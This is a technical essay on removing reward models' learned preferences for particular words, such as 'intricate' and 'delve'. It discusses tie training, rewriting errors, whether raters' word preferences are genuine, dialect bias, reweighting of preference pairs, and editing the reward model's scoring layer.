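In the earlier equation for the settled weights, Σθ = (2/β)μ, ties with random labels add nothing to μ, so they do not favour a word. They do add to the word's entry in Σ, because its squared difference is positive whichever response wins. This increases the penalty on any credit for the word.

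Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture and 1 − α the share of ties. With one measure of quality and one word, on which all the ties differ, the word's weight becomes

θ(word) = (2/β) × (s − kq) / (1/α − k²).

Without ties, α is 1 and this is the earlier formula. Adding ties increases the denominator, which shrinks the weight towards zero but never changes its sign. The numerator still contains the original bias, so no finite number of ties removes it completely.

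Moya and colleagues also derive a limit for many spurious features at once. If the features vary equally in all directions, the remaining weight is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

of its original size, where λ is the average squared difference per feature in ordinary pairs and τ is the same figure for ties. Suppose the ties vary five times as much as the ordinary pairs. If they make up a quarter of the data, at most 37.5% of the original weight remains. Ties with large differences in wording are therefore more effective than ties with slight ones.

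Simulations with linear models matched this prediction. In the study's neural networks, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when the correlation was reversed, and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test pairs. The benefit was hard to see with small training sets, where random error mattered more than bias.

In the hotel experiment, ties were pairs of hotels of nearly equal value whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible:

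| Relationship between irrelevant details and quality | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| None | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

The language model lost no accuracy on familiar comparisons and became much less dependent on details such as the size of the lobby. The number of ties used is unclear because Moya and colleagues report α as 0.3, which by their definition would make 70% of the training pairs ties, but also recommend a moderate number.

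### Selecting the most useful ties

Adding that many pairs to a real dataset would be expensive. *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Moya and colleagues, shows that many ties contribute little and that developers can identify the useful ones in advance.

Let d be the difference in spurious features between the two responses, and let m be the lead that the model's implicit reward gives the first response over the second. The tie's loss has the same form as for the sentence about the treaty, with m in place of w, so its derivative with respect to m is ½ tanh(m/2). Because m is β times the model's spurious weights multiplied by d, the gradient for those weights is

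(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

If the model gives both responses the same reward, m is zero and so is the gradient. Adding a pair that differs only in using "intricate" or "complicated" therefore has no effect on training if the model has no preference between the two responses. The gradient grows in proportion to m when m is small and levels off at (β/2) · d when m is large.

A strong push does not guarantee an improvement, because reducing one spurious weight can cause training to adjust others. In theory, the best ties are those with the greatest predicted effect on the model's total reliance on spurious features, but calculating this effect takes a lot of computation for a language model. Moya and colleagues therefore suggest the simpler rule of keeping the ties with the largest absolute value of m, which requires only the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to each response.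 If the features are normally distributed, this is the best rule that uses m alone.

They tested the rule with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel comparison. For the other, they took pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, always marked the safe one as chosen, and inserted between zero and eight blue diamond emojis into each response, usually more into the safe one. The diamonds resemble an overused word more closely than anything in the other studies of ties. Each tie consisted of the safe response with its diamonds and the same response without them.

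| Task, with the usual relationship reversed | Accuracy, 500 random ties | Accuracy, 500 selected ties | Accuracy, all 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

In the hotel task, 300 selected ties outperformed 750 random ones (60% fewer), and in the emoji task, 500 selected ties did so (a third fewer). In the linear simulations, 100 selected ties did as well as about 300 random ones.

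High accuracy on the reversed test could also mean that the model had begun to avoid the emoji. Moya and colleagues checked this with a test in which the number of diamonds was unrelated to which response was better. On this test, an aversion to diamonds would lower accuracy as much as a preference for them. Adding all 2,000 ties raised accuracy from 71.1% to 84.0%. The typical difference in reward between a response with diamonds and the same response without them fell from about 4.5 points to 0.8, so the ties had removed most of the preference without reversing it.

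Accuracy fell slightly, from 96.1% to 92.6%, on comparisons where the diamonds still indicated the safe response, because the model no longer used them as a clue.

The results also depended on when the researchers added the ties. The figures above come from models trained on ordinary pairs and ties together from the beginning. When the researchers instead added ties while continuing to train a model that already favoured the emoji, its accuracy improved, but the difference in reward did not shrink. A developer who has suitable ties may therefore still have to repeat preference training from the beginning to remove a verbal habit.

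Like the hotel test, this test measured which responses the model favoured. It did not measure how many emojis the model used in its own writing. The obvious next experiment would be to count them, and it would be easy to repeat with "intricate" in place of the diamond.

### Errors introduced by rewriting

Replacing a word rarely preserves the meaning as well as deleting an emoji, which restores the original text exactly. For example, an "intricate" compromise has many finely connected parts, whereas a "complicated" one may simply be hard to follow. If the replacement is less accurate, always labeling it the winner rewards the worse sentence, and labeling the pair a tie ignores a real difference.

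Longer rewrites have more room for such errors. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a longer version of an answer about exercise also adds a recommended duration and a claim about stress hormones. In an example from He and colleagues, the rewriting model was asked to put a direct answer first in a muddled response to the question of why cattle can fly. The original response had suggested that cattle have wings, and the model added "No—cattle cannot fly." The score rose by 2.7 points, but this may reflect the correction as much as the directness.

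He and colleagues reduced such errors by marking the phrases that express the behaviour, then asking the rewriting model to edit mainly those. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI judge gave these edits an average of 9.6 when they added a behaviour and 9.3 when they removed one. Unguided edits scored 9.4 and 8.0, so the guidance mainly helped with removal. The same model did the rewriting and the judging, although another model from the same developer gave similar scores. Human readers would still need to check whether the meaning had changed.

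Choosing ties by the size of m could make the problem worse. The model may strongly favour one version because of a word in it, or because the rewrite damaged the other version. Selecting only by the gap in reward would keep both kinds of pair. This could not happen in the experiments with hotels and emojis, where the researchers controlled exactly what changed. With rewritten prose, someone should read the selected pairs before training.

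The rewriting model can also add words that it overuses. A model asked to remove "intricate" may add "underscore", which GPT-4o-mini greatly overused in Juzek and Ward's abstracts. This risk is inferred from how the pairs are made rather than measured, and its consequences depend on how the pairs are labelled.

If developers rewrite only rejected responses, as Bharadwaj et al. and He et al. did, the added words are always in the rejected response. Suppose GPT-4o adds "underscore" to 5% of 1,000 rejected responses and the chosen ones do not contain it. The new data then include 50 discordant pairs for the word, and the response containing it is rejected in all 50. Discouraging "underscore" may be welcome, but training on these pairs would also penalise harmless words that GPT-4o tends to add. If the rewritten responses were the chosen ones, training would instead encourage the rewriting model's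 vocabulary.

Ties are safer in this respect, because random labels make responses containing any given added word win about as often as they lose. Rewriting both responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for their tests, would also help. For a single word, a developer could avoid the problem entirely by using a simple program to replace the word and having people discard the sentences that no longer work.

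### Deciding what counts as a tie

One objection to tie training is that someone must decide which responses are equally good, and developers who could judge quality reliably and without bias would have less need for a correction.

Moya and colleagues reply that ties need not be exact. Their method still worked with hotels that were only nearly equal in value. They also describe three ways to find ties, depending on how much a developer knows. If the unwanted feature is known, the developer can change it directly. If the developer only suspects certain features, such as length or formatting, rewrites can vary each one while preserving the content. If the feature is unknown, pairs from unrelated prompts can serve as approximate ties. They acknowledge that constructing ties systematically at scale is still an open problem.

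Their reply deals with random errors better than with biased ones. Suppose the person who identifies ties unknowingly credits the word "intricate" with 0.32 points, like the raters in the example. When this person calls two responses equal, the one with the word must be 0.32 points worse apart from that word. A reward model that detects this difference in quality can score the two responses equally only by giving the word the same 0.32 points. Adding more of these ties would reinforce the bias.

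Existing ties are of limited use. Adding the unused ties from NVIDIA's preference dataset with random labels would take almost no work, but the same raters produced them, so any preference they have for a word already affects their judgement that the responses are equal.

Rewritten ties avoid most of this difficulty because the judge does not have to compare whole answers. For the sentence about the treaty, the judge only has to decide whether "complicated" means the same as "intricate" there. Even then, calling the pair a tie is right only if the choice between the two words should not matter to the people the model serves.

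## Which of the raters' preferences are genuine

Developers who treat "intricate" and "complicated" as a tie, or who weight pairs until neither word has an advantage, assume that it should not matter to readers which one a model uses. The argument for rebalancing has three premises:

1. Raters sometimes choose a response because of a word in it.
2. The model should not learn this preference.
3. Developers can remove it without disturbing the raters' other preferences.

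Each premise can be true of one word and false of another.

### Do raters respond to the word itself?

There is little evidence that raters genuinely prefer the words language models overuse. Juzek and Ward's participants chose abstracts with more of these words 52.4% of the time, which could be chance, and the abstracts differed in many words at once, so the result doesn't show which words mattered. A preference this slight would probably decide only close comparisons, where raters' judgements are least reliable.

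*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, measured how consistently raters repeat their judgements. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better", but in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that raters did not notice when experimenters swapped their choices. If people fail to recognise their own choices, a slight lean towards a word may not be a genuine preference.

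But random answers can only hide a preference, not create one. Suppose raters answer at random in a share ε of comparisons, and a word wins a share p of the rest. Its overall share of wins is

½ + (1 − ε)(p − ½).

If attentive raters favour a word 55% of the time and half of all answers are random, the word wins 52.5% of comparisons. If attentive raters are indifferent, it wins 50%, however many answers are random. A consistent lean across many raters is therefore evidence of a real influence, even if no single label is reliable.

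Developers can test for this influence with pairs that are identical except for the word. If the true share were 52.4%, they would need about 2,900 independent ratings for that result to be significant at the 1% level. They would also need to test each word separately, because if they assumed that raters favour every overused word, they might correct a preference that does not exist. In Juzek and Ward's experiment, for example, "nuanced" seemed to put participants off.

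### Should the model learn the preference?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* sorts ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion, such as a score for a routine greeting. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the rater notices most. A measurement artefact comes from a flaw in the rating task. A genuine preference usually stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits their other attitudes.

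Testing whether a preference holds across equivalent wordings can mislead when the preference is about wording. Paraphrasing the responses may remove what the rater liked or disliked, making a sincere preference for plain English look unstable. Researchers can instead vary the instructions or the order of the responses.

A rater who skims may prefer an answer containing "intricate" because they take the word as a sign of care. Their genuine preference is for a careful answer, and with more time they would judge the care directly. A model that learns to rely on the word uses it without answering more carefully, so correcting the data serves what the rater wanted. Users who skim might be just as pleased by the word, but only because it misled them, and once it appears in good and bad answers alike, readers soon can't use it to identify the careful ones.

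A rater whose dialect uses "delve" freely would have a genuine preference for the word, not a mistaken one. The preference would last, and careful reading would not change it. A developer could justify removing it only by arguing that the model's users have different tastes. This case is hypothetical, since Juzek and Ward found no sign that the overused words are especially frequent in any variety of English they checked.

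A clinician who asks about supraventricular tachycardia wants that term in the answer, because "a fast heartbeat" also covers other conditions. This preference is about meaning, so it is not a lexical bias. A patient with the same question may want the plainer phrase. If a developer rebalances the whole dataset to reward the term less, the clinician gets a worse answer. The developer could avoid this by setting separate targets for professional and lay prompts, if the prompts show who is asking.

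### A word that readers like only once

Some readers enjoy the word "intricate" in one answer but not in every answer. This preference is genuine, but a preference pair cannot fully record it because the rater compares only two responses, while a user will read hundreds.

Suppose the word adds a points to an answer that someone reads in isolation, and each use becomes less welcome as the word appears in a larger share f of answers. The average benefit per answer is

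f × (a − b × f),

where b measures how quickly the reader tires of the word. The benefit is greatest when f = a / (2b), or when the word appears in every answer if that formula gives more than 1.

Two readers can produce the same preference data but want the word at different rates. If a is 0.1 for both, each chooses the answer with the word 52.5% of the time in a single comparison between otherwise equal answers. Suppose the first reader tires of the word quickly, with b at 0.5. The best share for this reader is 10%, and the benefit disappears at 20%. In the earlier example of a word that started in 1% of responses, strong optimization raised the share to 55%. At that share, the word makes answers about 0.1 points worse on average for this reader, which is as much as it improves an answer in isolation. If the second reader tires slowly, with b at 0.05, the best share is 100%.

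Reweighting the pairs cannot show which kind of reader the raters resemble. Raters who judge many pairs in a row may grow tired of a word, which could explain the result for "nuanced", but the labels do not record how often a rater had already seen it. A developer needs a target for how often the model should use the word, and has to get it from people who have read many answers.

### Zero or the measured human rate?

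Moya and colleagues build the second premise into their definitions. They call a feature spurious because it should not guide the model, "not because it cannot influence annotators". One of their examples is raters who prefer more formal responses when the content is equally good. They then make an invariance assumption, which is that human preferences stay the same if the spurious features change and the causal ones do not.

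The assumption contradicts the example if it describes raters, because someone who prefers formal wording at equal content does change preference when the wording changes. If it were true of raters, the first premise would be false, and a word could gain credit only through its association with quality or through flaws in training. The assumption makes more sense as a description of the preferences the model should serve, but then it is a choice the developer makes and the theory does not establish it. Tie training reduces the credit of whatever feature the developer varies in the ties, whether that is "intricate" or the clinician's technical term.

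If wording should not matter, a word should win half of the pairs that differ only in that word, so its target credit is zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead aim for the rate at which people choose a feature. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, which corresponds to a credit of log(0.209 / 0.791), or about −1.33. Reward models chose the more structured version in close to 90% of pairs, roughly the same rate as people, which corresponds to a credit of more than 2. By that target, a credit of zero would be too high for jargon and too low for structure.

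The measured rate includes whatever sways the raters, so a target based on hurried raters would preserve the effect of skimming. The rate also depends on how researchers combine votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority of three judges. If we ignore ties and suppose that every judge had the same chance of choosing jargon on every question, a majority rate of 20.9% implies that each judge chose it about 29.5% of the time, which changes the matching credit from −1.33 to −0.87.

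An average rate also doesn't show who wants the feature or when. A rate of 20% for jargon could mean that one in five readers wants it in every answer, or that every reader wants it in one answer out of five. Even so, the measured rate is a better target than zero when careful readers have a clear preference, as they do about jargon. Zero is a reasonable target for a word like "intricate" if the intended readers turn out to be nearly indifferent to it.

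In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find genuine preferences without first deciding which features are spurious. They assume that each rater responds to some of the text's hidden features, and that the genuine ones are those that all raters respond to. In their example, one rater responds to features 1 to 4 and another to features 3 to 5, so only 3 and 4 count as genuine. They prove that a model can recover the shared features if the raters vary enough, every rater responds to every genuine feature, and no spurious feature influences all of them.

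These conditions fail in the hard cases. The method would discard the clinician's preference for a technical term because other raters do not share it. If every rater is in a hurry and takes "intricate" as a sign of care, the method would count their preference for the word as genuine. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor that sways every rater looks the same as a real one. Their experiments cover only the other version of their theory, in which the developer identifies the spurious feature in advance.

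### When raters and users disagree

Juzek and Ward observe that complaints about "delve" have come mainly from the Global North, while companies often recruit raters in the Global South. These raters now influence the language of products used worldwide, whereas in the past such influence mostly ran from North to South. The raters are also in precarious work, so rebalancing could mean that better-placed users overrule them.

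One reply is that companies pay raters to judge on behalf of users rather than by their own taste. This is a good reason to favor users' tastes over raters', but only if the developer has measured them, because users include people in Lagos and Manila as well as those who complain about "delve" online.

The choice of raters can change many individual labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. In 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts who judged a pair disagreed with each other about half of the time.

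Most of these differences cancel out in averages. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates of the six language models in the dataset by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A word's win rate is also an average, so it might shift by a similar amount. That would be nearly as large as the 2.4-point lean in Juzek and Ward's experiment, so a word that one group slightly favours could be neutral to another.

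Some of this disagreement comes from taste, not carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which raters disagreed and found that the raters often wanted different lengths or formats, or had different personal tastes. Raters may prefer longer answers on average but still differ in how much detail they want.

### Dialect bias in reward models

Reward models can disadvantage users of a particular dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also known as African American Vernacular English. They used rules to translate 1,843 pairs from RewardBench into the dialect and kept the original labels. Every model predicted the labels less accurately after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

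All 17 models also gave the mainstream versions of responses higher scores on average, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Awkward translations may explain part of this gap, because speakers rated one of the translation methods only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Results were mixed on 2,365 texts that people had written and translated, with slightly more models favouring the dialect than mainstream English.

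Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in existing preference datasets and suggest that this partly explains the lower accuracy. News stories and scientific abstracts also contain little dialect, so a developer who compares a model's output with them to find overused words could mistake ordinary dialect words for overuse. With so little dialect in the preference data, there might also be too few discordant pairs to show how raters feel about those words.

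Testing words in isolation can also mislead. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used ten reward models to score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in standard English. Yang then used the models to score whole reasoning problems in both varieties, each followed by the same answer. Scores were slightly higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American Language on logic and planning problems. A developer who scored "delve" alone would therefore learn little about its effect within an answer.

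The way people write does not establish how they want a chatbot to write. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less appropriate for its role than one that used standard English. A developer who wants to serve these users would have to ask them what they prefer, and their answers would probably differ.

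### Who loses influence when developers weight pairs?

The third premise is that developers can remove the effect of a word and leave the raters' other preferences intact. This is difficult because a weight applies to a whole pair. If a rater chose a response for its accuracy and the response also contains "delve", giving the pair less weight also reduces the influence of the rater's judgement about accuracy.

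Some groups of raters lose more influence than others. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 discordant pairs for "delve", 800 judged by raters who are indifferent to the word and 200 by raters who use it freely. The response with the word wins 50% of the pairs in the first group and 80% in the second, or 56% overall. The developer weights the pairs to bring the overall win rate down to 50%, so each win counts as 0.89 of a pair and each loss as 1.14 pairs.

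| | Indifferent raters | Raters who use "delve" freely |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight, before | 80% | 20% |
| Share of total weight, after | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| Share of pairs the word wins, before | 50% | 80% |
| Share of pairs the word wins, after | 44% | 76% |

The second group loses only about 6% of its weight. More seriously, weighting barely changes this group's preference for the word and makes the indifferent raters appear to dislike it. The data are balanced only because this false dislike offsets the second group's real preference.

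If the developer downsamples by deleting wins at random until wins and losses are equal, the second group loses about 17% of its pairs, compared with 11% for the indifferent raters.

A developer could weight each group separately. This leaves the indifferent raters' labels alone and brings the second group's share of wins down to half. But it also reduces that group's effective sample size from 200 pairs to 128, so the group has less influence on everything else the model could learn from those pairs. That loss of influence would be hard to defend if the preference comes from the raters' dialect, and easier if it comes from skimming.

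Such losses are limited when the correction is small and accounts for quality. In the earlier example, weights that accounted for quality removed the raters' bias with almost no loss of effective sample size. The third premise is therefore plausible for a mild preference that most raters share. It is weakest when one group supplies most of the wins, which a developer cannot detect without knowing who made each judgement. Jha recommends keeping each rater's labels separate, and found that two of the four datasets he considered could not be used to compare groups of raters.

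### Checks for lost preferences

A developer can check whether rebalancing has removed genuine preferences by training one reward model on the original pairs and another on the rebalanced pairs, then comparing their accuracy on unseen judgements from each group of raters. Accuracy should stay about the same on pairs where the targeted word is absent or appears in both responses. If the rebalanced model is less accurate for only one group, the correction has removed something that group cared about.

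The test needs a fair amount of data. If the two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.10 / n), where n is the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs from a group, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a drop of less than about two points would be hard to tell from chance. An overall accuracy score would be even less sensitive to harm in a small group. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that training reward models on unstable labels did not visibly change the standard measures.

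The developer can also ask people to judge the most heavily changed pairs again. These are the pairs with the lowest weights and any whose labels the method swapped, as patterning does when it assigns negative weights. Raters should not see either the original or the new label, because people often fail to notice when their choices have been swapped, and their approval of a label would prove little.

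Raters will change some of their judgements when asked again, regardless of the correction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants did not repeat 41% of their slight preferences after three days. The developer therefore needs a control group of pairs that the correction did not alter and whose original preferences were equally strong. Only a difference between this group and the altered pairs would be evidence for or against the correction.

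The developer can also test whether a word caused the preference by showing half of the raters the original pair and the other half the same pair with the word replaced. If the response wins just as often without the word, the label reflected something else, and the developer should restore the pair's weight. If its advantage disappears, the word was responsible, unless the replacement changed the meaning. Giving some raters more time could show whether skimming caused the preference.

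Removing inconsistent raters instead can change the results a great deal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tested this on ratings of how harmful certain content is. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Developers should check which groups of raters such a filter removes before using it.

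Language models are a poor substitute for people in these checks. Jha tested three as judges, and all three agreed with crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with experts. A model judge could therefore approve a correction that suits one group and harms another.

A developer could test how often users want to see a word by randomly assigning them to versions of a model that use "intricate" in, say, 1%, 5% or 20% of relevant answers. Neither accuracy tests nor new ratings of single pairs can show this. After several weeks, the users would compare the versions without knowing the purpose of the test. The developer could also record whether they ask for rewrites or delete the word. Comparing results for the first answer and the fiftieth would show whether users tire of a word they liked at first.

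### Options that keep the original judgements

Developers can also reduce a word's influence without dropping, weighting or relabelling any pair. Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting more varied raters. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the word would win 53% instead of 56% if the raters who use "delve" freely judged 10% of the pairs instead of 20%. Those raters would lose influence here too, but only because other people had gained it. New raters would not help if the preference comes from the task, since people of any age or dialect can skim when short of time. Paying raters to read more slowly might help more.

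Another option is to record how the raters split instead of only which response won. If three of four raters choose a response, its "soft label" is 75%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on soft labels, using datasets with several ratings per pair. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and other work that treats the choice of a voting rule as a value judgement.

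Majority voting can also magnify a slight preference for a word. Suppose each rater independently chooses the response with the word 52.4% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equal. The majority of three raters then chooses it 53.6% of the time, and the majority of five 54.5%. With β at 0.1, full optimization would multiply the word's odds by 2.6 with soft labels, 4.2 with majorities of three and 6.1 with majorities of five. Soft labels avoid exaggerating the raters' preference and preserve the minority's votes, but they do not remove the preference.

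#### Editing the reward model

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, edits the reward model's scoring layer rather than the preference data. It changes only the weights, w, which the layer multiplies by the model's internal state, h, before adding a constant.

For each attribute, such as length, Liu and colleagues first train a small network to produce a number z that tracks the attribute. The network learns from natural differences between responses and, for most attributes, from rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute. They then calculate C, the covariance between h and z, which gives the direction in which the internal state changes as the attribute increases. The new weights are approximately

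w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C,

where λ sets the strength of the edit.

The covariance between the score and the attribute is w·C before the edit and (1 − λ) × w·C after it. When λ is 1, the score no longer rises or falls with the attribute on average. This resembles marginal balance and carries the same risk. If longer answers are also more careful, the edit can remove some of the credit they deserve for that care.

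Liu and colleagues limit this risk by testing the edited model on held-out preference pairs. For each attribute, they choose the edit strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on those pairs by more than a fixed amount. This limit applies to overall accuracy, so it may not protect a small group of raters whose preferences differ from the majority's.

BiasReducer selects the attributes that most affect the scores of a new set of responses, without using preference labels. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs from LMArena in which the response people rejected was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Since the longer response lost in every pair, a model that always scored longer responses lower would also do well. The test therefore cannot show whether the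 edited models became worse at recognising when people want a longer answer.

Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the models' answers from 1 to 10.

| Language model | Reward model | Average words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 4.29 |
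| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 4.01 |

The edit removed most of the length that training had added to Qwen's answers and made Llama's answers shorter than they were before training, with no clear loss of quality.

BiasReducer's seven attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, none of which is a single word. Adding "intricate" would be simple in principle, since a program can detect the word and people can check the rewrites. If the word occurred independently in 1% of responses, the 53,678 pairs that Liu and colleagues used for training would include about 1,060 pairs in which only one response contained it. It would be harder to tell whether the model represents "intricate" separately from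 formal style in general. If it does not, an edit aimed at the word could also lower the scores of other formal words.

An edit to the reward model's scoring layer is easier to reverse than a change to the training data, because the developer can restore the old weights without retraining the model. A developer could also keep two versions of the layer, one for clinicians that doesn't penalise technical terms and one for patients that gives plain language higher scores. DPO has no separate reward model to edit, so developers who use it would still have to change the pairs, their labels or the loss.
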